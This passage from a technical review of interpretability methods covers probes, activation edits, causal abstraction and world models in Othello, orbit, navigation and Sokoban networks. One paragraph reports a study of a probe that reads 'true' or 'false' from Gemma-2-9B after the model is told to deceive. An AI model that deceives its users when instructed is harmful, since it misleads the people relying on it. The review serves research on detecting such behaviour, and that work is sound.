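The random-walk network shows the gap most clearly. A probe can read the current location from it almost perfectly, yet in half of the comparisons the network allows different continuations from the same place, depending on the route taken there. Vafa and colleagues drew the street map that best fitted the network's routes, and it included streets with impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. A map drawn from correct routes with random errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real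 one, so occasional errors don't explain the result.

The exact scores depend on the 1 percent probability threshold for counting a turn as possible. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a method that needs no such threshold, and repeats the warning that probes can make an unsound model look sound.

The faults had practical consequences. Vafa and colleagues simulated detours by replacing some of the networks' chosen turns with random legal ones. For the network trained on shortest routes, the share of valid journeys fell from 99 percent to 69 percent when 1 percent of turns were detours, and to 8 percent when 10 percent were. The network trained on random walks still completed 97 percent of its journeys when half of its turns were detours.

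These networks resemble agents because they receive a destination and choose moves towards it, but their incoherent maps are not a counterexample to Richens and colleagues' theorem. The theorem assumes competence at a wide range of goals, and the first two networks are competent only on journeys like those in their training data. In Li and colleagues' terms, any world model they have is at best local, meaning it holds only for a subset of situations.

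The random-walk network was robust despite its poor compression score. Nayebi's aliasing theorem may explain why. It penalises an agent only for merging different situations, which this network almost never did, and not for failing to recognise the same situation twice. When the network allows different continuations from the same situation, it is wrong about some of them, but it may rarely choose the wrong ones. Three networks are too few to establish this pattern, but results from Othello also fit it. A network trained on synthetic games did well on both kinds of test and coped with detours, while one trained on championship games failed both, even though the two scored similarly on standard tests.

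Training networks to predict several future turns at once can also reduce the incoherence. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that networks trained this way had better compression scores on the Manhattan routes. This makes sense, because two situations can allow the same next turn but rarely the same next several turns.

### Orbits without gravity

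In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later asked whether a network trained on planetary orbits would discover the mechanics behind them. They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions on new systems had an R² above 0.9999.

Their test, called an *inductive bias probe*, examines how the network extrapolates from new data and doesn't read its activations. The researcher creates many small datasets in which the correct outputs depend only on the proposed state, and trains a separate copy of the network on each. If the network has organised its knowledge around that state, it should extrapolate in the same way from inputs that share a state and differently from inputs that don't. For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and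 relative velocities. Across 100 such datasets, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to output the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Even after training on 1 percent of the true forces in our solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. They then used data from 10,000 solar systems and a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and did not depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law every time from a model that received the true state.

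An experiment with Othello suggests what such networks may learn instead. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the right next moves. The original training had rewarded only predicting the next move, so the network could treat boards with the same legal moves alike without making its predictions worse.

The orbit network, however, arguably does have a model of the dynamics by Richens and colleagues' definition. Its output accurately approximates how positions change, at least for orbits like those in its training data, although this world has no actions. The network lacks a particular description of the state that it can reuse for new tasks. The dispute over whether it has a "world model" is therefore partly about whether the term should refer to approximating the dynamics or to having such a description.

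Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to details of the design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. It had not learned this well, as a linear probe could read the coordinates from the symbols' internal codes only with an R² of about 0.86. A network that places planets inaccurately can't compute the distances that gravity depends on.

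Liu and colleagues instead trained transformers on simpler orbits with continuous coordinates, and varied how many past positions the networks received. When a network received only two, a linear probe could read the gravitational force with an R² of about 0.999. When it received 100, the force was less readable (about 0.9), but a probe could read the shape of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. The networks given two positions seem to compute forces, while those given 100 seem to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted more accurately, so good prediction does not determine which internal description a network uses.

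These scores call for the same caution as other probe results. The strength of the sun's gravity is fixed in this dataset, so the force depends only on the planet's current position. Kutluozen and colleagues showed that a linear probe can read smooth functions of the state even from random features, and Liu and colleagues report the best score across many parts of the network. The contrast between the two kinds of network, which differ in how much of the past they take as input, is therefore better evidence than either score alone. But it doesn't show whether the force-computing network would apply Newton's law when retrained on a new task.

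### What a state representation contributes

An agent that plans with a transition function needs some encoding of the current state, because the function takes that state as an input. The state that a probe reads may be this input, but reading it gives no information about the transition probabilities.

The encoded state may not contain enough information to predict the next state. For example, a planet's next position depends on its velocity as well as its current position. A probe could therefore read every planet's position perfectly from a network that does not encode the velocities needed to predict where the planets go next. Researchers can test whether a state is adequate by checking whether, given the next action, it predicts the next state as well as the entire history does.

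Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this property. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can look back at all its earlier inputs, so it doesn't have to gather everything relevant into its current internal state. They train the transformer together with a small second network that predicts the transformer's next internal state from the current one and the next input symbol. They prove that if these predictions and the transformer's own next-symbol predictions are both perfect, the internal state contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future.

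This gives the transformer a state that changes by a consistent rule, but the small network computes that rule, and the transformer can run without the network. Finding such a state in an agent would not show whether the agent itself computes where its actions lead.

The evidence that the robot in the flat has a dynamics model would be stronger if its activations encoded, before it moved, the square each of its four moves would lead to. A planner that compares all four moves has to compute those squares, but the robot with a table of directions has no need to compute the three it will not visit.

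## Testing whether the agent uses what a probe reads

A network can encode a fact in a form that a probe reads perfectly and still compute its output without it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network small enough to check by hand. It takes in a number x, computes three activations and combines them with fixed weights:

(h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x)

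output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

A probe can read x without error from either h₁ or h₃, but h₁ has a weight of zero in the output. When the input is 1, changing h₁ to 5 leaves the output at 1, while changing h₃ to 5 makes the output 5. These edits show that the network uses h₃ and not h₁, which the probe results alone can't show.

An agent *uses* encoded information if its decisions depend causally on that information, in the way the information's content predicts. Li and colleagues' "causal" condition is similar. Researchers test for use by erasing the information, overwriting it or swapping it between two runs.

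### Erasing, overwriting and swapping

Let w be a vector of length 1 in the direction that a linear probe reads. To erase what the probe reads, a researcher replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (w·h) w

One test removes the probe's direction from the network's activations, which makes the probe's weighted sum the same for every input. Other directions may carry the same fact, so a method called INLP trains a new probe on what remains, removes that probe's direction too, and repeats. If the agent uses the fact, its performance should fall.

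Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues called this kind of experiment *amnesic probing* in 2021. They found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much a task depends on the information it reads (recounted in *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026). Later methods search for the smallest set of directions to remove, or calculate the removal with a single formula.

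Linear erasure can miss information that a network stores non-linearly. Robot B stores two numbers that differ exactly when the charger is on the right. Each number averages one half whichever side the charger is on, so linear erasure changes nothing and the robot keeps turning the correct way. Concluding from this that the robot doesn't use the charger's side would be a mistake.

Overwriting replaces the fact with another value. AlterRep takes the directions that INLP finds and pushes the activations across each probe's boundary, for example from "left" to "right". Other methods train a non-linear probe and adjust the activations in small steps until the probe gives the new value. Overwriting allows a more specific prediction than erasure. If the sign's message is erased, the robot should turn at random, but it might also do that if the edit had simply damaged it. A robot given the opposite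 message should reliably turn the other way.

An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, takes the new value from another run of the same network. The researcher runs the network on a base input and a source input, then copies part of the source activations into the base run. For a single direction v of length 1, the edit is

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base) v

A well-chosen pair of runs can show whether v carries the sign's message or the turn that message usually leads to. In the base run, the sign reads "left" and the robot's task is to reach the charger, so it turns left at the junction. In the source run, the sign reads "right" and the task is to reach the end of the hall without the charger, so the robot turns left again. Copying v from the source run into the base run should make the robot turn right, which it does in neither original run, if v carries only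 the sign's message. The robot should still turn left if v carries the chosen turn.

Geiger and colleagues generalise this reasoning in a framework called *causal abstraction*. A researcher writes a small algorithm that might explain the network's behaviour and matches each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network. Swapping a variable's value in the algorithm should then have the same effect on the output as swapping the corresponding activations in the network. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) define *interchange intervention accuracy* as the percentage of swaps for which the two outputs match. They regard the algorithm as a faithful explanation of the network under the swaps tested if this accuracy is 100 percent.

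The directions are usually unknown in advance. *Distributed alignment search*, from the same group, finds them by training a rotation of the activations until swapping the chosen coordinates produces the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

### What makes an edit convincing

An edit may fail to change behaviour because the agent doesn't use the fact, or because the edit left most of the fact in place. It may also change behaviour by damaging something else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) use *validation probes* to measure both incomplete edits and unintended damage. They train these probes on data that wasn't used to train the probes that guide the edits.

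*Completeness* is how fully an edit changes its target. When the edit replaces one of two possible values with the other, completeness is the probability that the validation probe then assigns to the new value. After an erasure, completeness is 1 if the validation probe gives both values equal probability and 0 if it gives either value all the probability. *Selectivity* is how little the edit changes the validation probe's output for other facts (Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name is a different quantity). *Reliability* is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, so an edit that does nothing scores zero despite its perfect selectivity.

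Canby and colleagues tested these methods on BERT, which had to choose between "lock" and "locks" in sentences about a boy with some keys. Each edit was meant to target information about whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, without affecting information about whether the nearer noun ("keys") was singular or plural. The table gives scores for the final layer, at each method's most reliable setting.

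| Method | Kind of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear overwriting | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Non-linear overwriting | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger edits were more complete but less selective, and no method was reliable in every layer. Non-linear overwriting did best in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

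INLP and AlterRep use the same probes, yet their completeness differs by a factor of three. Canby and colleagues suggest that erasing a property, as INLP does, creates activations that no sentence could produce, because every English noun is either singular or plural. The validation probes were not trained on such activations, so the low scores for erasure may partly reflect the probes' errors.

BERT originally chose the correct verb form 98.6 percent of the time. Under most settings, AlterRep lowered that accuracy almost to zero. An edit that only damaged the network would have lowered it to about 50 percent, so BERT was systematically choosing the form that matched the new value. But the final layer feeds straight into the word predictions, so this result reveals little about what the earlier layers use.

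The edit should also have a larger effect than a random edit of the same size. Tiwari and colleagues included this control when they studied a probe that reads "true" or "false" from the language model Gemma-2-9B after the model has been told to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the model's activations as a sum of a few directions, or *features*, chosen from 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and separately by how strongly small changes in them affected the model's answer. Only 2 features were in the top 16 of both rankings.

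Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer for 13 percent of statements, compared with 6 percent for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 percent for 16 random features. On 800 statements, removing the shared features changed 86 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 from "false" to "true", as one would expect if those features had supported "true".

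Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so some of these features' larger effect comes from how they were selected. When the researchers ranked the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, with an effect of 12.2 percent for 28 shared features and 8.5 percent for 28 probe-only features. The probe-only features still had far more effect than random features, which had an effect of 1 percent.

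### Edits that create their own effect

An edit can change behaviour exactly as predicted and still work through a route that the network doesn't normally use. In the three-activation network, h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second activation, h₂, would affect the output but is always zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it *dormant*. They consider a swap along the direction that combines the two:

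v = (1, 1, 0)/√2

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). The swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base activations, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This makes v appear to carry the input to the output, even though v has no h₃ component. The swap adds half of the difference in h₁, which the output doesn't depend on, to h₂, which normally never changes.

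Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2. The model had to complete sentences in which John gives something to Mary, and they used distributed alignment search to find a direction that encodes which name came first. They searched both the hidden activations of one MLP (a block of neurons within a layer) and the *residual stream*, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each swap removed. At 100 percent the model has no preference on average, and above that it prefers the wrong name.

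| Swap | MLP: preference removed | MLP: answers changed | Residual stream: preference removed | Residual stream: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the model, but swapping them along one direction removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect disappeared once Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. For a direction in the residual stream, most of the effect remained. Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions to be common, because the output weights map at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions of the MLP's activations to zero.

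Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and see these effects as facts about how networks encode information. They also think the evidence is weak, because swapping the MLP direction changed only 4.2 percent of answers, whereas they had found accuracies of around 85 percent in another language model. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components may contribute to one answer, so a component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

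Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for illusions rejects good explanations. In the toy network, the obviously correct direction is h₃, or (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the check would classify h₃ as an illusion too.

But that calculation depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as a swap along a direction normally requires, makes the output 5 again. This weakens Wu and colleagues' objection, although they expect rescaling to strengthen it. The supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling. Because the toy network has only one output, dropping the disconnected part reduces both directions to the same one, so the check gives the same result for both. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the roles in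 their toy example are artificial, since rotating the hidden activations would exchange them.

A swap of the entire state is a more useful comparison. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to the effect of swapping all of it. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In GPT-2's MLP, swapping the direction alone has an effect of 46.7 percent and swapping the entire state has an effect of −8 percent, so the rest must contribute about −55 points. On balance, the natural differences between the sentences at that location do not make the model prefer the other name.

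Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of this excess to training. Distributed alignment search usually trains a direction to make the new answer as likely as possible, so it tends to find directions whose effects the rest of the state would normally offset. On film reviews, editing the learned direction in one small language model moved the answer three times as far as swapping the entire final state. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of the full swap, most of the excess disappeared. Even Makelov and colleagues' successful case in the residual stream shows some excess, with an effect of 140.7 percent for the direction and 123.6 percent for the full swap.

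### Alignment maps that can fit any algorithm

A rotation can only select directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the map between activations and the algorithm's variables can be any invertible function. They prove that every algorithm for a task is then a perfect causal abstraction of every network that solves the task, under four further assumptions:

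- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every output is reachable from some setting of each layer's activations.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.

Because every input produces distinct activations, a powerful enough map can compute any variable of the algorithm from them and store it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map converts the coordinates back into activations, and it can produce ones that lead the network to the required output. In that case, the map performs the computation that the experimenter attributes to the network.

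The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe the construction as extreme overfitting, and the resulting map needn't work on new inputs. But in their experiments, maps trained on some examples also worked on others. These experiments used the same name-completion task as Makelov and colleagues, with an algorithm that records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 percent interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

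During the training of a model with 410 million parameters, the most powerful map was almost perfect at every stage, although the model began to learn the task only at around step 3,000. A linear map approached perfect accuracy only once training was complete, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's own performance. The restriction to linear maps is therefore what made the test informative here. (The non-linear maps did not fit everything. On a task about comparing numbers, one proposed algorithm stayed near 50 percent with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited size of their maps.)

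This repeats the dispute over how powerful a probe should be, and the same precautions help. A researcher can choose the class of maps in advance, test on new inputs and repeat the search on an untrained copy. Allowing only linear maps risks missing codes like those that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear code in a pretrained large language model. This may be partly because most searches have used linear methods.

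### Readable but unused, used but hard to read

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a vision transformer that counts one to ten objects in simple images. The network divides each image into patches, and each of its 12 layers computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. A separate summary token collects information from the whole image. Huang and Chang trained linear probes to read the count from individual tokens, and compared the results with the effects of swapping the same tokens between images with different counts.

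In the final layers, probes read the count from the objects' tokens with more than 90 percent accuracy, but swapping those tokens did not change the answer. The rest of the network doesn't use the count in those tokens; by then, the answer depends on the summary token.

In the middle layers, by contrast, probes read the count poorly from the objects' tokens, but swapping one of those tokens changed the answer. When Huang and Chang replaced the object's token in the one-object image with the same object's token from the two-object image, the network answered "two", although the image still had only one object.

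The swap doesn't show that the network uses a count that the probe missed, because it replaced the entire token, which may carry something cruder, such as a sign that there is another object elsewhere. Another test supports this explanation. Copying a rectangle's token from an image of three objects into an image of the rectangle alone raised the answer from one to two but never to three, so the token pushes the answer in the right direction without specifying the count.

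The summary token's count was also readable from the middle layers onwards, but swapping the token changed the answer only in the final layers. After a swap in the middle layers, later layers may have rewritten the token using the unedited object tokens. A null result therefore applies only to an edit at one place and time. Huang and Chang tested 20 pairs of images on one trained network, so it is unclear how general the pattern is.

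A model's own answers sometimes show, without any edits, that it isn't using what a probe can read. Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight language models text descriptions of technical drawings and asked how two elements were related, for example whether two lines were parallel. There were eight possible answers, so uniform guessing would score about 0.125 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Linear probes scored between 0.683 and 0.725, but the models' own answers scored between 0.028 and 0.344. Fine-tuning on only 400 labelled pairs substantially improved the answers of the three models they tried it on. Before fine-tuning, the models had information that would have helped them but did not use it effectively. The agent-structure theorems don't apply to such cases, because they assume that the agent is competent at the task.

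### Changing a whole trajectory

These experiments check a single answer after each edit. A stricter test checks whether one edit leads to the correct sequence of later states. Liu and Chen (2026) tried this in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. The network's internal state has 192 numbers, and its training data included trajectories in which one disc's velocity suddenly changed.

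They first compared the network's state with and without such a change in 1,024 cases and found the directions that captured most of the differences. They then fitted a linear formula that converts the discs' current state and a requested velocity change into an edit along those directions. On new trajectories, they applied the edit once, let the network run for 12 steps without further observations, and compared the result with the correct trajectory from a simulator.

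Editing along one or two directions was not enough, but editing along four was. Liu and Chen then repeated the same procedure, unchanged, on three newly trained networks, requiring at least 80 percent of trajectories to pass in each of two conditions.

| Network | Passed, no collision | Passed, with collision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| 2 | 100% | 92.2% |
| 3 | 71.1% | 97.3% |

Two of the three networks met the requirement in both conditions, the standard Liu and Chen had set in advance. Random edits of the same size failed in all three, and edits to the wrong disc or at the wrong time also failed to produce the intended trajectory. The collision cases are the most informative because the edit specifies only a new velocity, so the network itself must compute how the collision changes. This is evidence of a dynamics model as well as a state representation.

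Without controls, their position edits would have looked successful. The edited networks passed the basic accuracy criterion at every size of change, but so did networks with random edits and networks with no edit. Edits to the wrong disc also worked too well.

A researcher can insert a change through the four directions, but they are not a complete model of the discs. By a linear approximation, only about 2 to 3 percent of the edit's influence remained within them after one step, and the rest had spread through the other dimensions. The network also makes predictions but no decisions. The equivalent test in an agent would check whether an edit changes a whole sequence of moves. The researcher would have to limit new observations, because a robot with a working camera would soon receive pictures that contradict the edit.

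### Is the test circular?

Richens and colleagues object that using such edits to establish that an agent has a world model risks being circular. The experiments require the agent to behave, after each edit, as if the world had changed accordingly. In their view, this amounts to assuming that the agent has low regret under interventions. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent with low regret under a rich enough set of changes to its environment must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that requiring consistent behaviour under edits already assumes a causal world model.

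The test isn't circular, because the experimenter doesn't assume that the agent will respond consistently to edits. The experimenter edits the activations and observes what happens, and the agent can fail, as Liu and Chen's networks did with positions. If passing implies that the agent has a causal model, then passing is strong evidence for one, which is what a test should provide. The objection would be decisive against a theorem that had consistent behaviour under edits as its premise. Richens and colleagues want to derive a world model from competence alone, and such a premise would assume most of the conclusion.

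This test can be circular because distributed alignment search trains an edit to produce the predicted behaviour. That behaviour is therefore weak evidence unless it extends to new inputs and does not appear when the same method is applied to an untrained network. Sutter and colleagues' results show how much of this behaviour a flexible map can produce by itself. An edit fixed in advance would avoid this problem.

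Ordinary edits also probably don't meet the conditions of Richens and Everitt's theorem. The theorem concerns changes to the environment that the agent knows about and handles well. An edit changes the agent, not the environment, so an edited robot that turns towards the wrong end of the hall does worse in the actual flat. Even if we judged the robot by the flat that its edited activations encode, the theorem would require good decisions under every mixture of a large family of changes, and most experiments edit only one or two facts.

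A robot that just turns whichever way the sign said would pass every test that edits the sign's message, although it has no model of where its moves lead. The experiment shows that the robot uses a particular piece of information, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't show. But the experiment isn't stronger overall, because only the theorem covers every transition in the environment.

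An edit to encoded *dynamics* could test both. Suppose the slipperiness of the floor varies between episodes, and a probe reads from the robot's activations that driving east now succeeds with probability 0.7. The researcher overwrites this with 0.5 and offers the robot the eleven bets on ten attempts. Without the edit, an optimal robot bets on "more than k" for every k up to 6. If success has probability 0.5, that is the better bet only up to k = 4, because "more than 4" and "at most 5" each have probability 0.623. The edit should therefore reverse only the bets at k = 5 and k = 6.

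If the recovery procedure then returned 0.45 instead of 0.65, and random edits of the same size did not have this effect, the robot would be using the encoded probability to choose its bets. If the estimate stayed at 0.65, the robot might be using another copy of the number, or a table of bets that doesn't involve the number. In either case, its policy would still determine the transition probability, as the theorem requires.

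## What has been found inside trained game-playing and navigation agents

Researchers have tried some of these tests on trained networks that play board games or find their way around houses. They read the current position from some networks and a plan of future moves from others. In one case they found rules of movement in the network's weights. None of these networks satisfies all the premises of Richens and colleagues' main theorem, so the findings can't confirm or refute it, but they do show what kinds of internal structure training can produce.

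### The board in an Othello network

The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a transformer that has no goals. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2022, Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move from the earlier ones. They used 20 million games of random legal moves, so nothing in the training data favoured winning. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), the network predicts legal moves more than 99 percent of the time.

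The original researchers trained a non-linear probe for each square to classify it as black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), these probes had an error rate of 1.7 percent on the trained network and 26.2 percent on one with random weights. Linear probes did little better than chance, which suggested that the network encoded the board non-linearly.

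In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes work well if each square is labelled "mine", "theirs" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. A disc's colour depends on whether it belongs to that player and on whose turn it is. Reading the colour from this code is therefore as hard for a linear probe as reading the charger's side from robot B's memory.

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compares the probes with a simple predictor that knows which player placed each disc but ignores every change of colour. This predictor is right about black, white and empty squares 80 percent of the time, while the linear probe is right only 74 percent of the time. The linear probe's result is therefore no evidence that the network keeps track of colour changes. With "mine" and "theirs" as labels, the linear probe reaches 99 percent and the simple predictor 81 percent, so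 the activations must reflect most of the changes. Garg also trained non-linear probes for the colours, which reached about 89 percent, closing 45 percent of the gap between the simple predictor and perfect accuracy. The original non-linear probes reached 98.3 percent, presumably because the researchers trained them differently.

Both earlier groups also edited the encoded board, and the network's predicted moves changed to fit the new position. Othello-GPT therefore has a state representation that it uses to predict moves.

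Later work looked for the rules that update the board. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) summarise two examples in *From States to Dynamics*. Lin and colleagues, in a 2024 post titled "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics", reported a neuron that fires after a capturing move and changes the encoded ownership of the trapped discs. Singh and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to each neuron and found that neurons that check whether a move would trap discs are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. The network seems to rely on many narrow rules instead of one general procedure. These rules could still be a dynamics model in the sense that Richens and colleagues use, if together they produce accurate results.

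Cao and colleagues inserted illegal moves into games and trained linear probes to distinguish them from legal ones. They also built a label-free detector that measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector identifies the illegal one about 68 percent of the time, or 75 percent when it uses features from a sparse autoencoder. They haven't tested whether the network uses this information. A move's legality also doesn't specify what the move leads to, so a probe for legality reads at most a small part of the dynamics.

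Regret is undefined for Othello-GPT because it has no goals, so the theorems about agents don't apply to it. Vafa and colleagues' result about prediction comes closer to applying, but it requires next-step predictions that are always correct, and Othello-GPT gives illegal moves a combined probability of about 7 percent near the end of a game.

### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) studied networks that do pursue goals. A simulated robot has to reach given coordinates in a virtual copy of a real house. It can't see and receives only the destination and its own position and heading, so it discovers walls by trying to move forward and failing. The researchers rewarded it for progress and arrival, and gave its recurrent network no component for storing maps.

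In houses it had never visited, the blind robot reached its destination 95.1 percent of the time. Its path efficiency, which compares its route with the shortest one and counts failures as zero, was 62.9 percent. A robot with a depth camera had a similar success rate (94 percent) but a higher path efficiency (83 percent). The blind robot almost always failed without memory, and its performance improved as it could remember more steps, up to a thousand, so its decisions depend on information from long before.

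Wijmans and colleagues trained a decoder to take the robot's final memory and draw the free space around its route. They scored each drawing by the area it shared with the true map, divided by the area that either one covered. The average was 32.5 percent, compared with 12.5 percent for memories that an untrained network formed along the same routes. Some of the detail came from the decoder, which had learned what houses look like. For example, when the robot had followed one wall, the decoder often drew a second wall parallel to it.

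A map of free space contains more than the robot's current state. It shows where a forward move will succeed, which is part of that house's transition function. A probe can read this part because it varies from house to house.

Wijmans and colleagues also transplanted the first robot's final memory into a second robot, which they had trained to use such memories, and had it make the same trip. The second robot's path efficiency was 85 percent, 22 points higher than the first robot's. This was only 13 points higher than with an empty memory or one from an untrained network, so something other than the memory's content must explain the other 9 points. The memory helped equally on the return trip, and the second robot took shortcuts through places the first had not visited.

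The transplant resembles a probe more than an edit, because the second robot learned to read the memory during training. The transplant shows that the memory contains useful spatial information, but not that the first robot used a map to choose its route. A more direct test would move a wall in the first robot's encoded map and check whether that robot changed its route to match.

The results also depended on the agent's sensors and training. Wijmans and colleagues found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents with a depth camera, and suggested that sight allowed simpler solutions. When they trained a blind agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes, like the robot with a lookup table. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one.

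The agents also remembered little about detours. Decoders that predicted an agent's past positions made larger errors for loops that had brought it back to roughly where it started. Nayebi's aliasing theorem allows this, because the agent does not have to keep information about a detour that no longer affects the best route.

These agents do not seem to meet the premise of the main theorem. They handle many destinations, but each goal has a depth of one, while even a bet on a single attempt has a depth of three. They also fail in about 5 percent of episodes, and a limit on regret for every goal would rule out complete failure on any achievable goal. Nayebi's theorem suits them better because it limits average regret and concerns memory, although nobody has offered these agents the bets it describes.

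### Plans in Sokoban agents

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. DRC, a network design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, plays the game well. It is *model-free*, meaning it learns from rewards and has no component that its designers built or trained to predict the next state. Each of its three layers stores a set of numbers for every square, and the network updates all three layers three times before each move.

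Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in such an agent. For each square, they trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either prediction could also be "never". Each probe's input was only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square.

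Probes trained on the network's activations were far more accurate than the same kind of probe trained on the raw observation. That baseline is weak, because the contents of a single square reveal little about a route across the board. Expanding the probe's input from one square to a 3 × 3 patch improved accuracy considerably on the raw observation but only slightly on the activations. The agent had therefore combined information about distant parts of the board and stored the result at the squares it concerned.

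The probes read a plan, since the labels describe the agent's own future moves and their effects on the boxes. A plan contains less information than a transition function, which also covers moves the agent does not intend to make.

The plan also changed as the agent computed. When Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved over the 15 extra updates this allowed. In one level, the agent first planned to push a box down a corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box, but then switched to a longer route. The decoded routes often grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.

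To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues designed 400 levels, each with a short and a long route. In 200 of them the agent had to walk to another part of the board, and in the other 200 it had to push a box to a distant target. At every step, they added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route. They also added a vector for the first move of the long route until the agent made that move. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table compares these edits with random vectors of similar size.

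| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors' success varied between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 points, so some random disturbances were evidently enough to drive the agent off the short route. The probe vectors worked much more reliably. They can't simply have disrupted the agent's play, because it also had to finish the level.

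### Harder levels and different edits

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and tested it on hard levels from a standard collection. Their probes, which read all three layers at once, predicted where the agent and the boxes would go, which box the agent would move next, and which target it would fill next. The probe for box directions predicted more than 90 percent of box moves 50 steps ahead.

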